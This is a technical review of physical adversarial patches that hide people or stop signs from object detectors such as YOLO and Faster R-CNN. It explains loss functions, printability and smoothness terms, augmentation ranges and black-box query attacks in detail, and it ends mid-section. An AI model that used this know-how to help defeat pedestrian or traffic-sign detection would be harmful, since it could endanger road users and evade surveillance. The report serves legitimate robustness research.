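# Physical adversarial patches against object detectors: what noise and brightness augmentation add

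## What is a physical adversarial patch, and what does a detector compute?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern of limited size, optimised to cause a vision model to make errors when the patch appears in an image. This report concerns patches against object detectors, which are programs that take an image as input and return a list of rectangles, each with a label and a score. Cars, drones and surveillance systems rely on them. A detector may fail to list a person carrying a suitable patch, although human onlookers can see both the person and the patch.

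Much of the research on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gives a wrong output) concerns image files, where the attacker edits pixels directly and can keep the change too small to notice. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, separate this digital setting from the physical one, where the attacker controls only objects in front of the camera. A patch suits the physical setting because it is not meant to go unnoticed and can change a small area as strongly as the printer allows. Researchers test patches digitally, by pasting them into image files, and physically, by printing and filming them. The share of the digital effect that remains in the physical test is the patch's digital-to-physical transfer. Designers usually vary noise, brightness and contrast at random during optimisation, hoping to raise that share.

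### From pixels to boxes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the first detector in the YOLO family. The detector resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. One pass through a neural network then produces two candidate boxes and 20 class probabilities for every cell. This gives 98 candidate boxes per picture, most of them on empty background. Each box has four coordinates and a confidence value, which combines the probability that an object is present with the expected fit of the box. Later versions turned the confidence value into what the patch literature calls the objectness score, the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object.

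YOLOv2, the target of several early physical attacks, has a finer grid of 19 by 19 cells with five candidates in each, or 1,805 in all. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that each candidate has its own objectness score and 80 class scores. The detector multiplies the objectness score by each class score and discards any candidate whose product falls below the confidence threshold, which is 0.25 by default. A candidate centred on a stop sign, with an objectness of 0.8 and a stop-sign score of 0.9, gets 0.72 and is kept. Several neighbouring candidates on the same sign will probably pass too, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

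If a patch cuts the objectness from 0.8 to 0.25, the product drops to 0.225 and the box disappears, even though the "stop sign" score is still 0.9. But non-maximum suppression then no longer deletes the neighbours of that box, and one of them can replace it. To hide the sign, the patch has to push every candidate on it below the threshold at once. It helps the attacker that the network computes each box from a region wider than the box itself, so pixels beside an object can affect its score. Lee and Kolter (2019) exploited this in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* with a patch that touches none of the objects in the scene and still suppresses nearly all of YOLOv3's detections, including some relatively far from the patch.

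Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions that may contain an object, then classify and refine each one. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced transformer detectors, which start from a small fixed set of learned queries and output all their predictions in parallel, without non-maximum suppression.

Current YOLO models have become somewhat more like transformer detectors. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense output of 8,400 candidates, each with four coordinates and one score per class, but no separate objectness score. By default the model uses another output, which returns at most 300 boxes and needs no suppression step. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), the larger versions of its successor, YOLO27, use transformer decoding. An attack designed to lower objectness must target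 the class scores instead in YOLO26. Much of the older patch literature uses YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and those results may not carry over to these newer models.

### Three kinds of error, and how to count them

A patch can hide an object, invent one or change its label. Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign by putting either a poster or stickers on it. They also put stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLOv2 reported stop signs there in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. When only the label changes, the detector still draws a box around the object but names it wrongly. In a digital test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), Faster R-CNN labelled an altered stop sign a vase.

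A detector's box counts as correct if its label matches the object and it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but tends to reduce precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, 2018), and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. *DART* (2024) uses both this mAP and a stricter version that also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

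Attack success rate (ASR) starts from the objects that the detector finds without the patch and gives the share that it misses with the patch. Take a test set with five stop signs and two imaginary patches:

| Test | Signs found | False boxes | Recall | Precision | AP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | n/a |
| Patch A | 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
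| Patch B | 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0% |

Patch A hides two signs. Patch B hides none, but it produces four false boxes that all score higher than the true ones. The standard calculation takes, at each level of recall, the best precision available at that level or beyond. For patch B this is four correct boxes out of eight, so AP is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the test has a second class, say people, with an AP of 0.6 throughout, mAP falls from 0.7 to 0.5 under either patch. Yet a car that stops for signs would stop for exactly the same signs under patch B as under no patch. (Had the four false boxes scored lower than the true ones, AP would have stayed at 0.8.)

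*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (2019) describes patches that the detector classifies as faces. These false detections lower AP, which looks like success even if the attacker wanted no detections at all. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes another case, in which a detector draws several overlapping boxes on one object but none meets the overlap threshold for a correct detection. AP then counts a miss and several false detections, although the detector clearly responded to the object. ASR ignores the extra boxes but usually keeps the same threshold, so it can still count an object as hidden when its box is only badly placed.

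A fall in mAP alone is weak evidence that a patch hides anything, because mAP combines different kinds of error. Some papers avoid this problem by reporting the errors separately. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) gives separate rates for vanished, invented and misclassified objects alongside mAP. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports that, with its patch present, a detector for radar images missed 41% of targets and raised about one false alarm per image.

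ASR also needs careful interpretation because papers define it differently. Eykholt and colleagues divide the number of video frames without a detected stop sign by the total number of frames. This rate includes frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign, for instance because the sign was still far away. For attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses the share of test images with such detections, while *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographed patches, counts the patches that overlap at least one detection. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) finds both AP and ASR hard to interpret for its patches and proposes measures of the fall in objectness instead, though it still reports AP in an appendix.

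### From the file to the detector

A patch starts as a file of exact colour values and reaches the detector as a small block of pixels, and every step in between can change it.

A printer can reproduce only a limited range of colours and shifts many of those, so patch optimisation often includes a penalty for unprintable colours. Two prints of the same file can also differ. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that colour accuracy varied between 3D prints and had to model that error. Sunshine brightens the print, a lamp may tint it, gloss can wash out part of it, and a shadow may cover only half. The lens adds perspective and blur, and the patch appears smaller with distance.

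The sensor turns the light into numbers and adds random noise, which matters most in the dark. If the light exceeds the sensor's upper limit, clipping gives different bright tones the same maximum value, and no later step can recover the lost detail. The image signal processor (ISP) then turns the raw readings into a finished colour image, correcting the white balance, removing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting contrast. Manufacturers tune these operations differently, so two cameras can deliver different versions of the same patch. Compression may remove more fine detail before the picture leaves the camera.

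Resizing is easy to overlook and can destroy more of the patch's pattern than any other step. A patch 40 cm wide, photographed from 10 metres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 40 pixels wide in the image. If the software then shrinks the frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 for the detector, the patch is only about 13 pixels wide and any finer detail is lost.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered 100 cropped pictures of stop signs with three attack methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative method. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack made almost no difference. They attribute this to the fine grain of the pattern,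 which the camera could no longer resolve. That is plausible, but YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at this distance, which left the attack little room to show an effect.

Adding random noise during optimisation roughly simulates sensor noise. Random changes to brightness and contrast approximate variation in lighting and exposure, and some of the printer's colour error. Optimising a patch for its average effect over such random changes is called expectation over transformation (EOT). These changes don't reproduce a shadow across half the patch, or an image signal processor (ISP) that treats each region of the picture differently.

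### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack the attacker can see the target model's parameters and can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects each score. In a black-box attack the attacker cannot. One common black-box method is to optimise the patch on a model that the attacker does possess and hope that it also fools the target. (Guesmi and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, but many papers on patches count it as black-box.)

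Eykholt and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same videos. They had optimised their poster on YOLOv2, which missed the stop sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, whose parameters they had not used, missed it in 85.9% indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. With two stickers in place of the poster, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames and Faster R-CNN in 18.9%. The black-box rates may overstate the attack's success. The Faster R-CNN program reported only detections with a score of at least 80%, a far higher threshold than YOLOv2's, so a modest loss of confidence was enough to count as a miss.

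### The dispute of 2017

The adversarial patch got its name from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which attacked classifiers, models that give a whole picture one label. Placing its printed sticker next to a banana changed a classifier's answer from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. The sticker had been optimised over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, so an attacker could use it without knowing the scene. When the paper appeared in December 2017, researchers had been arguing since the summer about whether physical attacks worked on detectors. In the July paper with the A4 prints, Lu and colleagues also drove a car towards altered signs and saw a wrong label in just two frames. They concluded that a majority vote over frames would protect an autonomous car. Evtimov and colleagues then made posters and stickers that caused road-sign classifiers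 to misread a stop sign. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected those signs about as well as plain ones. The classifiers had received signs already cropped and resized, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector must find its own box and rarely places it exactly. The group that made the stickers replied in December with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). It presented new stickers, optimised to work wherever the sign stood in the picture, and in the accompanying video YOLOv2 detected the sign only from close up. That same month, three of the four researchers who wrote the October paper also fooled Faster R-CNN. Of their three printed signs, only the one with the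 most extreme pattern worked at all well, and they acknowledged that poor contrast with a tree behind it may have helped.

The two sides ended up agreeing more than their papers' titles suggest. Patterns made for a single view fail when the camera moves, but patterns made for many views can survive if they are large and conspicuous. It is less clear whether these patterns endanger a car. If a detector misses a sign in 72.5% of outdoor frames, a simple majority vote across frames would miss it too, but Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the detector in isolation. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This argument is strong for stop signs but weaker for patches that hide pedestrians, because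 a map can't list pedestrians in advance.

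## How is a patch designed against a detector?

The sticker that made a classifier report a toaster instead of a banana does not work against Faster R-CNN. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted it into a photograph of several objects, and the detector still recognised all of them. Against a classifier, the sticker only has to make one wrong class outscore the right one. Faster R-CNN considers about 20,000 regions of a picture, and the sticker has to change the outcome in every region that covers an object.

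Suppressing most of the candidates on an object is not enough. Suppose that 20 candidates on one person pass the confidence threshold and that a patch suppresses each of them with a probability of 90%. If the candidates were independent, all 20 would disappear only 12% of the time. (Real candidates overlap and tend to fall together, so the true odds are better than that.)

The patch also has to work at positions and sizes that the attacker can't know in advance. The first patterns that Eykholt and colleagues made for YOLOv2 stopped working when they moved the stop sign elsewhere in the picture, probably because a detector also uses an object's surroundings. A pattern must also work at many places within the bounding box because, as Lu and colleagues had pointed out, detectors place their boxes inexactly.

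### Hiding a person, step by step

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out the method that many later attacks follow. Their patch is a cardboard square about 40 cm wide that a person holds in front of the body, and their target is YOLOv2. Unlike stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colours, people differ in clothing, build and pose, may face towards or away from the camera, and have no fixed spot for a patch. Thys and colleagues therefore optimised one patch over photographs of many different people from the INRIA pedestrian dataset.

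The procedure first runs YOLOv2 on the unaltered photographs and records a box around every person it finds, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. The program then pastes the current patch, which begins as random colours, at the same position relative to each box, in the middle of the person. Before pasting, it rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees, changes its size, adds random noise, and varies the brightness and contrast. These random changes are the photometric and geometric augmentation that should prepare the patch for printing and filming.

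Next the program runs YOLOv2 on the patched photographs and takes the highest objectness score in each one. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each input to a network affects its output, then shows how to change each pixel of the patch to lower that score. The program changes the pixels slightly and repeats the process. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights using fixed pictures, this process keeps the weights fixed and changes only the patch. Backpropagation has to work through every step from the patch to the score, including the pasting and the random changes, so the program can use only transformations that allow this.

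Taking the maximum score makes sense because a single candidate above the threshold is enough for a detection. At each step, the gradient comes only from the highest-scoring candidate. Once that candidate's score falls below another's, the optimiser lowers the other score instead.

A patch optimised for objectness alone could contain colours that no printer can produce and detail that no camera can resolve. Thys and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of three terms:

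total loss = α × non-printability score + β × total variation + maximum objectness

The weights α and β set the balance, and Thys and colleagues chose them by trial. The non-printability score comes from earlier research on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. It adds up the distances between each patch pixel's colour and the nearest colour in a set of printable ones.

Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. For a pixel p(i,j) in row i and column j, the contribution is

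√((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

and the total is the sum over the whole patch. Take a grey pixel with a value of 0.2, with a neighbour of 0.6 below it and a neighbour of 0.5 to its right. It contributes √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, whereas a pixel in an evenly coloured area contributes nothing. A low total therefore means smooth areas and few abrupt changes.

Smoothness matters because fine detail disappears with distance. Eykholt and colleagues first limited only the overall size of the change to the sign, which produced very pixelated patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away. Using a total variation term gave smoother patterns that worked from further away. But this term also restricts which patterns the optimiser can produce, so giving it a large weight may prevent the optimiser from finding one that fools the detector.

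Another way to keep a patch printable and fairly smooth is to restrict what the optimiser can change. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a patch with a fixed palette of printable colours, divided into cells around 256 seed points so that it resembles military splinter camouflage. The optimiser moves only the seed points, so it adjusts 512 coordinates instead of nearly 200,000 colour values, and the loss needs no extra terms for printability or smoothness. The method has been tested only digitally so far. In those tests, repainting the finished patterns with a different palette removed almost all of their effect, and lightening a single dark green in one pattern raised the detector's AP by about 0.17. A printer that reproduces colours poorly could therefore weaken such a patch considerably, even if every colour in the palette is printable in principle.

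### Which score should the patch lower?

YOLOv2 multiplies objectness by the class score, so lowering either one could remove a box. Thys and colleagues made patches that minimised objectness, the "person" score, or the product of the two. They pasted each kind of patch into the INRIA test images and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found at a confidence threshold of 0.4. The right-hand column below compares each result with that of a random-noise patch.

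| Patch | People detected | Reduction compared with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | n/a |
| Random noise | 87.14% | n/a |
| Minimises the class score | 77.58% | 11% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% | 55% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% | 70% |

The first row is 100% by definition, because the people YOLOv2 found in the unaltered images served as the correct answers. A patch of random noise hid about 13% of them just by covering part of the body. The patch that minimised the class score hid only slightly more.

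Thys and colleagues noticed that minimising the class score tended to make the detector assign the person to another class. YOLOv2's class scores for a box form a probability distribution over 80 classes, so "person" can fall only if another class rises. One of the patches that minimised the product of objectness and class score looked like a teddy bear, and the "teddy bear" class seemed to outweigh "person". Objectness can fall without another score rising, and lowering it reduces the final score for every class.

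This explains part of the ranking but probably not all. If YOLOv2 labels a person as a teddy bear, that person is still missing from its list of people, so a patch that reliably switched labels should have reduced recall too. Lowering the objectness of a box may be easier than giving another class the highest score when the box also contains a visible head and legs. Thys and colleagues did not test this. They were more concerned that a patch resembling a teddy bear would work less well on detectors trained without that class.

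The ranking may also depend on the detector. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), patches optimised on YOLOv2 to hide a car succeeded against YOLOv3 in 13.8% of cases if they minimised the class score, 11.7% if they minimised the product and 10.5% if they minimised objectness. This reverses the order above, although the differences are small and every type of patch failed in most cases. The patches did not transfer to two detectors with a different architecture.

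For real cameras, a more serious limitation is that Thys and colleagues tested the patches with the same random transformations they had used to optimise them. The results therefore show that the optimisation worked under its own assumptions about noise, brightness and contrast, but not whether those assumptions match what a printer and a camera do. Thys and colleagues also did not compare patches made with and without the augmentation.

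They also printed a patch and filmed people holding it. They reported that it worked "quite well" but gave no counts. Its position seemed to matter a lot, because the optimisation had always put it at the centre of the body. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports much weaker results for the patch in later digital tests on eight other sets of images, seven of them from driving. YOLOv2 had an average mAP of 76.3% with the patch and 81.7% with a random one, and the attack success rates were 21.9% and 17.1% respectively. Pedestrians in driving images are often small, so the patch covers few pixels. The gap between these results and the 26.46% recall on INRIA suggests that the original patch depended heavily on the kind of image it was optimised for.

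### Stop signs and two-stage detectors

Eykholt and colleagues had used a similar loss a year earlier to hide stop signs from YOLOv2. They minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any of the detector's boxes, along with total variation and a non-printability score, while randomly placing and rotating the sign. A mask set where the pattern could appear, which was the whole octagon for the poster and two horizontal bars for the stickers. When part of the sign left the camera's view, YOLOv2 often detected the version with stickers again. This did not happen with the poster, probably because some of its pattern was always visible.

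Eykholt and colleagues needed a two-part loss to make YOLOv2 report a stop sign where there was none. The optimiser first raised the objectness of a box to 0.2, then worked to raise its stop-sign score. Once that score passed 0.5, the product of the two values exceeded 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the detection threshold in this experiment. The resulting stickers were more sensitive to size, surroundings and camera movement than the ones that hid a sign. The researchers suspected this was because they had included fewer transformations in the optimisation.

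Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN discard most of their proposed regions before classifying the rest. This step either keeps or drops each region, so it provides no useful gradient for the optimiser. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) worked around this by running the first stage normally in every round and treating the surviving regions as fixed. They averaged the classification loss over those regions and calculated the gradient through the second stage only. This is an approximation, because a changed pattern can lead to different regions in the next round, but they found that it worked well enough.

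ShapeShifter alters a stop sign so that the detector labels it as a chosen class, such as "person", or as anything other than a stop sign. Its loss penalizes differences from an ordinary sign, and the attacker can set the weight of this penalty. A low weight makes the pattern more conspicuous but also more robust. Chen and colleagues altered only the red area, so people could still read the white letters.

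They printed the signs and photographed them indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Faster R-CNN labelled the "person" sign as a person in 87% of the photographs when the sign was optimised with a low penalty, and in 13% when the penalty was higher. The optimisation did not simulate oblique views, and at 60 degrees the detector recognised even the most robust patterns as stop signs.

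Chen and colleagues then filmed the more conspicuous signs from a car driving slowly towards them in a car park, with an ordinary stop sign beside them for comparison. Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary sign in every frame.

| Printed sign | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Given another label | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Target "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
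| Any other class | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is much stronger physical evidence than the footage from Thys and colleagues, since it includes frame counts and a control in the same video. It also shows that a patch can cause a different kind of error from the one its loss targets. Chen and colleagues optimised these signs to change the label, but in most frames the detector reported nothing there. Minimising the class score worked better for them than for Thys and colleagues, perhaps because the pattern covered most of a flat object whose appearance hardly varies.

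The signs worked mainly on the model Chen and colleagues had made them for. Six other detectors, several of them closely related to that model, still found the third sign in all 15 indoor photographs.

### Placing the patch on or beside the object

A patch on an object covers some of the pixels that the detector needs, and it moves with the object. A patch beside the object can affect detection only because the network computes each box from a wide region of the image. However, the attacker can place it without access to the objects, and one patch could hide several of them.

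DPatch was an early attempt to design a patch against a detector. Liu and colleagues put a small square in the corner of each picture and used the detector's ordinary training loss, but with a false label that marked the patch as the only object present. Adjusting the patch to minimise this loss tends to make the detector treat it as the only object. In the targeted version, the attacker also chooses the patch's class. A 20-by-20-pixel patch with the target class "television" reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 1.0%. Liu and colleagues also found that the regions the detector selected as likely objects were concentrated around the patch instead of spread over the picture.

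The choice of class made a large difference. After the same number of rounds, mAP fell to 0.4% with a "cow" patch, but only to about 25% with a "bike" patch and 33.5% with a "boat" patch. Position hardly mattered, since the "bike" patch gave nearly the same result in a fixed corner as at random places. All of these tests were digital.

Lee and Kolter found a flaw that rules out a direct physical version. Liu and colleagues had never limited the patch to valid pixel values. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, the optimiser could choose 1.7, which no image file can store and no printer can reproduce. Lee and Kolter repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with and without clipping the values to the valid range, and compared it with a method of their own:

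| mAP of YOLOv3 | Unclipped patch | Clipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| DPatch loss | 9.2% | 39.6% |
| Lee and Kolter's loss | 0.3% | 13.8% |

The two tests differed in more than clipping. The unclipped patches stayed in one corner at a fixed size, whereas the clipped ones appeared at random positions and varied in size, rotation and brightness. These harder conditions may account for some of the loss of strength in the right-hand column. The comparison within each column is still fair, and Lee and Kolter's method is clearly stronger in both.

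Their method is also simpler. They keep the true boxes and labels as the correct answer and change the patch to make the detector's training loss as large as possible:

new patch = clip(old patch + step × sign of the gradient)

The optimiser raises or lowers each pixel value by the same small step, depending on the sign of the gradient for that value. It then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit.

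Lee and Kolter suggest that the DPatch loss stalls because it places the only "correct" object in a single cell of YOLO's grid, and the candidate responsible for that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, continuing to report everything else adds little to the loss, and in practice the detector often reported both. When the loss uses the true boxes instead, every cell that overlaps an object contributes, and the loss rises most when the detector misses every object.

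They printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam running YOLOv3 live. The patch suppressed detections even of moving objects, as long as the patch itself stayed still. It affected objects less when they were further away. At the side of the picture it had to be larger to affect them, and it could not suppress the most confident detections. Like the printed test by Thys and colleagues, this demonstration did not include success rates.

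Placement and coverage also matter for patches on the object. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, camouflage patterns pasted as squares onto people in ordinary photographs reduced AP by only 0.02 to 0.06 compared with unoptimised patterns in the same colours. When the patterns covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, the reduction was 0.32 to 0.43. The two tests differ in their pictures as well as their coverage, but swapping the patterns between them helps separate the causes. Patterns optimised for clothing reduced AP by only 0.04 to 0.07 as squares, and patterns optimised as squares reduced it by only 0.06 to 0.08 as clothing. A large area therefore helps only if the pattern was optimised in that form.

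### Detectors without an objectness score

If a detector has no objectness score, an attack has to target the class scores, which were the worst target in the experiment by Thys and colleagues. They may be a better target on newer models. YOLOv2's class scores must add up to one, so lowering the "person" score raises at least one other. Newer YOLO models calculate each class score separately with a sigmoid, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the "person" score can fall without another rising.

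Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, applied the procedure of Thys and colleagues to 28 detectors and adapted the loss to each detector family. For YOLOv7, which still has an objectness score, they minimised the highest objectness. For YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and the transformer detector RT-DETR, they minimised the highest class score over all boxes. In each case they minimised the value before the sigmoid. The sigmoid is nearly flat at a score of 0.99, so an optimiser working on the final score would receive a very weak gradient.

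YOLOv10 requires a further change because it has two outputs. During training, one assigns several boxes to each object and the other assigns only one. In normal use, the first is switched off and the detector relies on the second, which needs no non-maximum suppression. Bayer and colleagues minimised the sum of the two outputs' highest class scores, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* takes the same approach. Both outputs draw on the same network, so including the first probably gives the optimiser more information about which features to suppress.

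With the new loss, patches optimised on the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best to other detectors, while those optimised on YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR transferred badly. Patches from most other families even did more damage to YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR than patches optimised on those detectors, although a patch should normally do best against the model it was optimised on. This suggests that minimising the highest class score is a poor way to find patches on these two architectures, and that weak white-box results there are not good evidence that the detectors are safe.

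Some newer losses also take account of where the boxes are. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* points out that lowering scores alone can leave smaller boxes on part of a person, such as the head. Its loss is the highest product of objectness, class score and overlap (IoU) with the largest person in the picture, taken over the ten most confident candidates. When the loss used overlap alone, the optimiser reduced it to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high and the detector still found the person.

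This loss still needs an objectness score, so the patches were made on older detectors and had to transfer to newer ones that lack this score. In digital tests, their attack success rates were 33% to 52% against RT-DETRv2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, depending on the pair of models. There is no result for random patches on these three detectors, but on older ones they reached 12% to 20%. A detector without an objectness score therefore requires a different optimisation, but it can still be attacked with a patch made on another model.

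Two designs from April 2026 combine several loss terms. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) proposes a loss that lowers the confidence of all pedestrian candidates, reduces their overlap with the true boxes, and reduces the overlap among the most confident boxes. The last term is meant to help non-maximum suppression remove those boxes, but it is unclear why it would. Suppression removes a box only when it overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one, and the term makes such overlap less likely. The term also has no obvious purpose against a detector that doesn't use non-maximum suppression.

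*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lowers the average confidence instead of the maximum, and adds terms for the class scores and for smoothness (total variation). It optimises the patch on two detectors at once, adjusting how much each counts as it goes, so that the patch depends less on the peculiarities of either. However, the average confidence can fall a long way while one candidate remains above the threshold. Once the smoothness term reaches a lower limit, further smoothing brings no benefit.

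An attacker who can see only the detector's final list of boxes has no gradient and cannot use these losses directly. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) instead try to reduce the highest confidence of whichever class the detector originally ranked first. Their program makes random variations of the patch, submits each one to the detector, and changes the patch to be more like the variations that lowered the score most. It also searches for the best position and enlarges the patch when progress stalls.

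An attack counts as a success only if the detector's confidence falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less in the picture without any random transformations. The attack succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer detector. These rates are not comparable with those of Thys and colleagues, because the program makes a new patch for every image, whereas a printed patch has to work in scenes the attacker has never photographed. A success also doesn't necessarily mean that the detector no longer reports an object. In one example, its confidence in "boat" fell sharply, but it then reported a cat with 0.92 confidence.

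## What do noise, brightness and contrast augmentation do to the patch?

The random changes that Thys and colleagues make to their patch are a form of expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* introduced this method in 2017 for making images and 3D-printed objects that fool classifiers. The attacker chooses a range of changes that printing and filming might cause, then searches for the input that works best on average across them.

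For a patch p that should hide objects from a detector, this means minimising

average over x and t of L(x with t(p) pasted in)

Here x is a random photograph, t is a random transformation, and L is the loss, such as the highest objectness score. The program can't calculate this average exactly because the possible transformations are endless, so it estimates it at each step by drawing a few transformations, calculating the gradient for each one and averaging the results. A single estimate can be far off, but the estimates are correct on average, so their errors largely cancel over thousands of steps. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses the same method in an attack on traffic-sign classifiers.

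The result depends on which alterations the attacker chose. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* calls its chosen alterations a proxy for the physical world and doesn't guarantee that an attack will work under others. The proxy worked fairly well for two printed objects. A classifier labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. But the paper includes no printed object optimised without EOT for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how much each transformation contributed.

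### What happens to a pixel

The usual model of photometric change is a single line:

new pixel = clip(contrast × pixel + brightness + noise)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and clipping keeps them in that range. The program normally draws one contrast value and one brightness value for the whole pasted patch, and a separate noise value for every pixel and colour channel.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.6 and the program draws a contrast of 1.2, a brightness of +0.1 and noise of −0.05. The new value is 1.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.77. If the optimiser raises the original pixel by 0.01, the new one rises by 0.012, so this step multiplies the gradient by the contrast during backpropagation. Brightness and noise don't scale the gradient, but they change the image used to calculate it.

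With the same contrast and brightness and no noise, a pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.18, which the program clips to 1. Changing the original pixel to 0.89 or 0.91 would still give 1, so the gradient is zero and this draw contributes nothing to the pixel's update.

The most common ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 for contrast and ±0.1 for both brightness and noise. With these ranges, pixels between 0.25 and about 0.67 never clip. A pixel of 0.9 clips in about 24% of draws, and a pure black or white pixel clips in half of them, so extreme colours receive a usable gradient less often. They also become less extreme on average, with white at about 0.94 and black at about 0.03. This loosely resembles the output of a printer that can't produce full black or white, although the clipping wasn't designed for that purpose.

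"Contrast" is a slightly misleading name for multiplying pixel values. Multiplying pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.24 and 0.96, which raises their average from 0.5 to 0.6. An ordinary contrast control would spread them around their average, giving 0.14 and 0.86. Kornia's *2D intensity transforms* documents the ColorJitter function of a widely used image library, where "brightness" is the multiplication and "contrast" blends the picture with its average grey. Two papers can therefore use the same words for different operations.

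Thys and colleagues brighten or darken only the patch, not the person holding it. This matches the effect of a poor print, or of a lamp that lights the patch more than its surroundings. A longer exposure would brighten the whole frame. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* comes closer to the effect of exposure by multiplying the whole patched image by a random brightness factor.

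### Which ranges do researchers use, and why?

The paper by Thys and colleagues does not give the ranges for its noise, brightness and contrast changes, but the code does. An adapted copy of that code, *patch_transformer.py*, multiplies by 0.8 to 1.2 for contrast, adds up to ±0.1 for brightness, and adds uniform noise of up to ±0.1. Whoever adapted the file could have changed these values, but *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* gives the same ones and describes its method as adapted from that of Thys and colleagues.

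*DAP* (Guesmi, Ding et al., 2023), which presents a patch for T-shirts, uses the same numbers, and *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis et al., 2025), which attacks classifiers, uses nearly the same ones. *CapGen* (2024) uses the same contrast range with different noise. *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb et al., 2025), which presents an attack on traffic lights, uses much wider changes of brightness. In the table, "×" marks a factor and "±" an amount added or subtracted.

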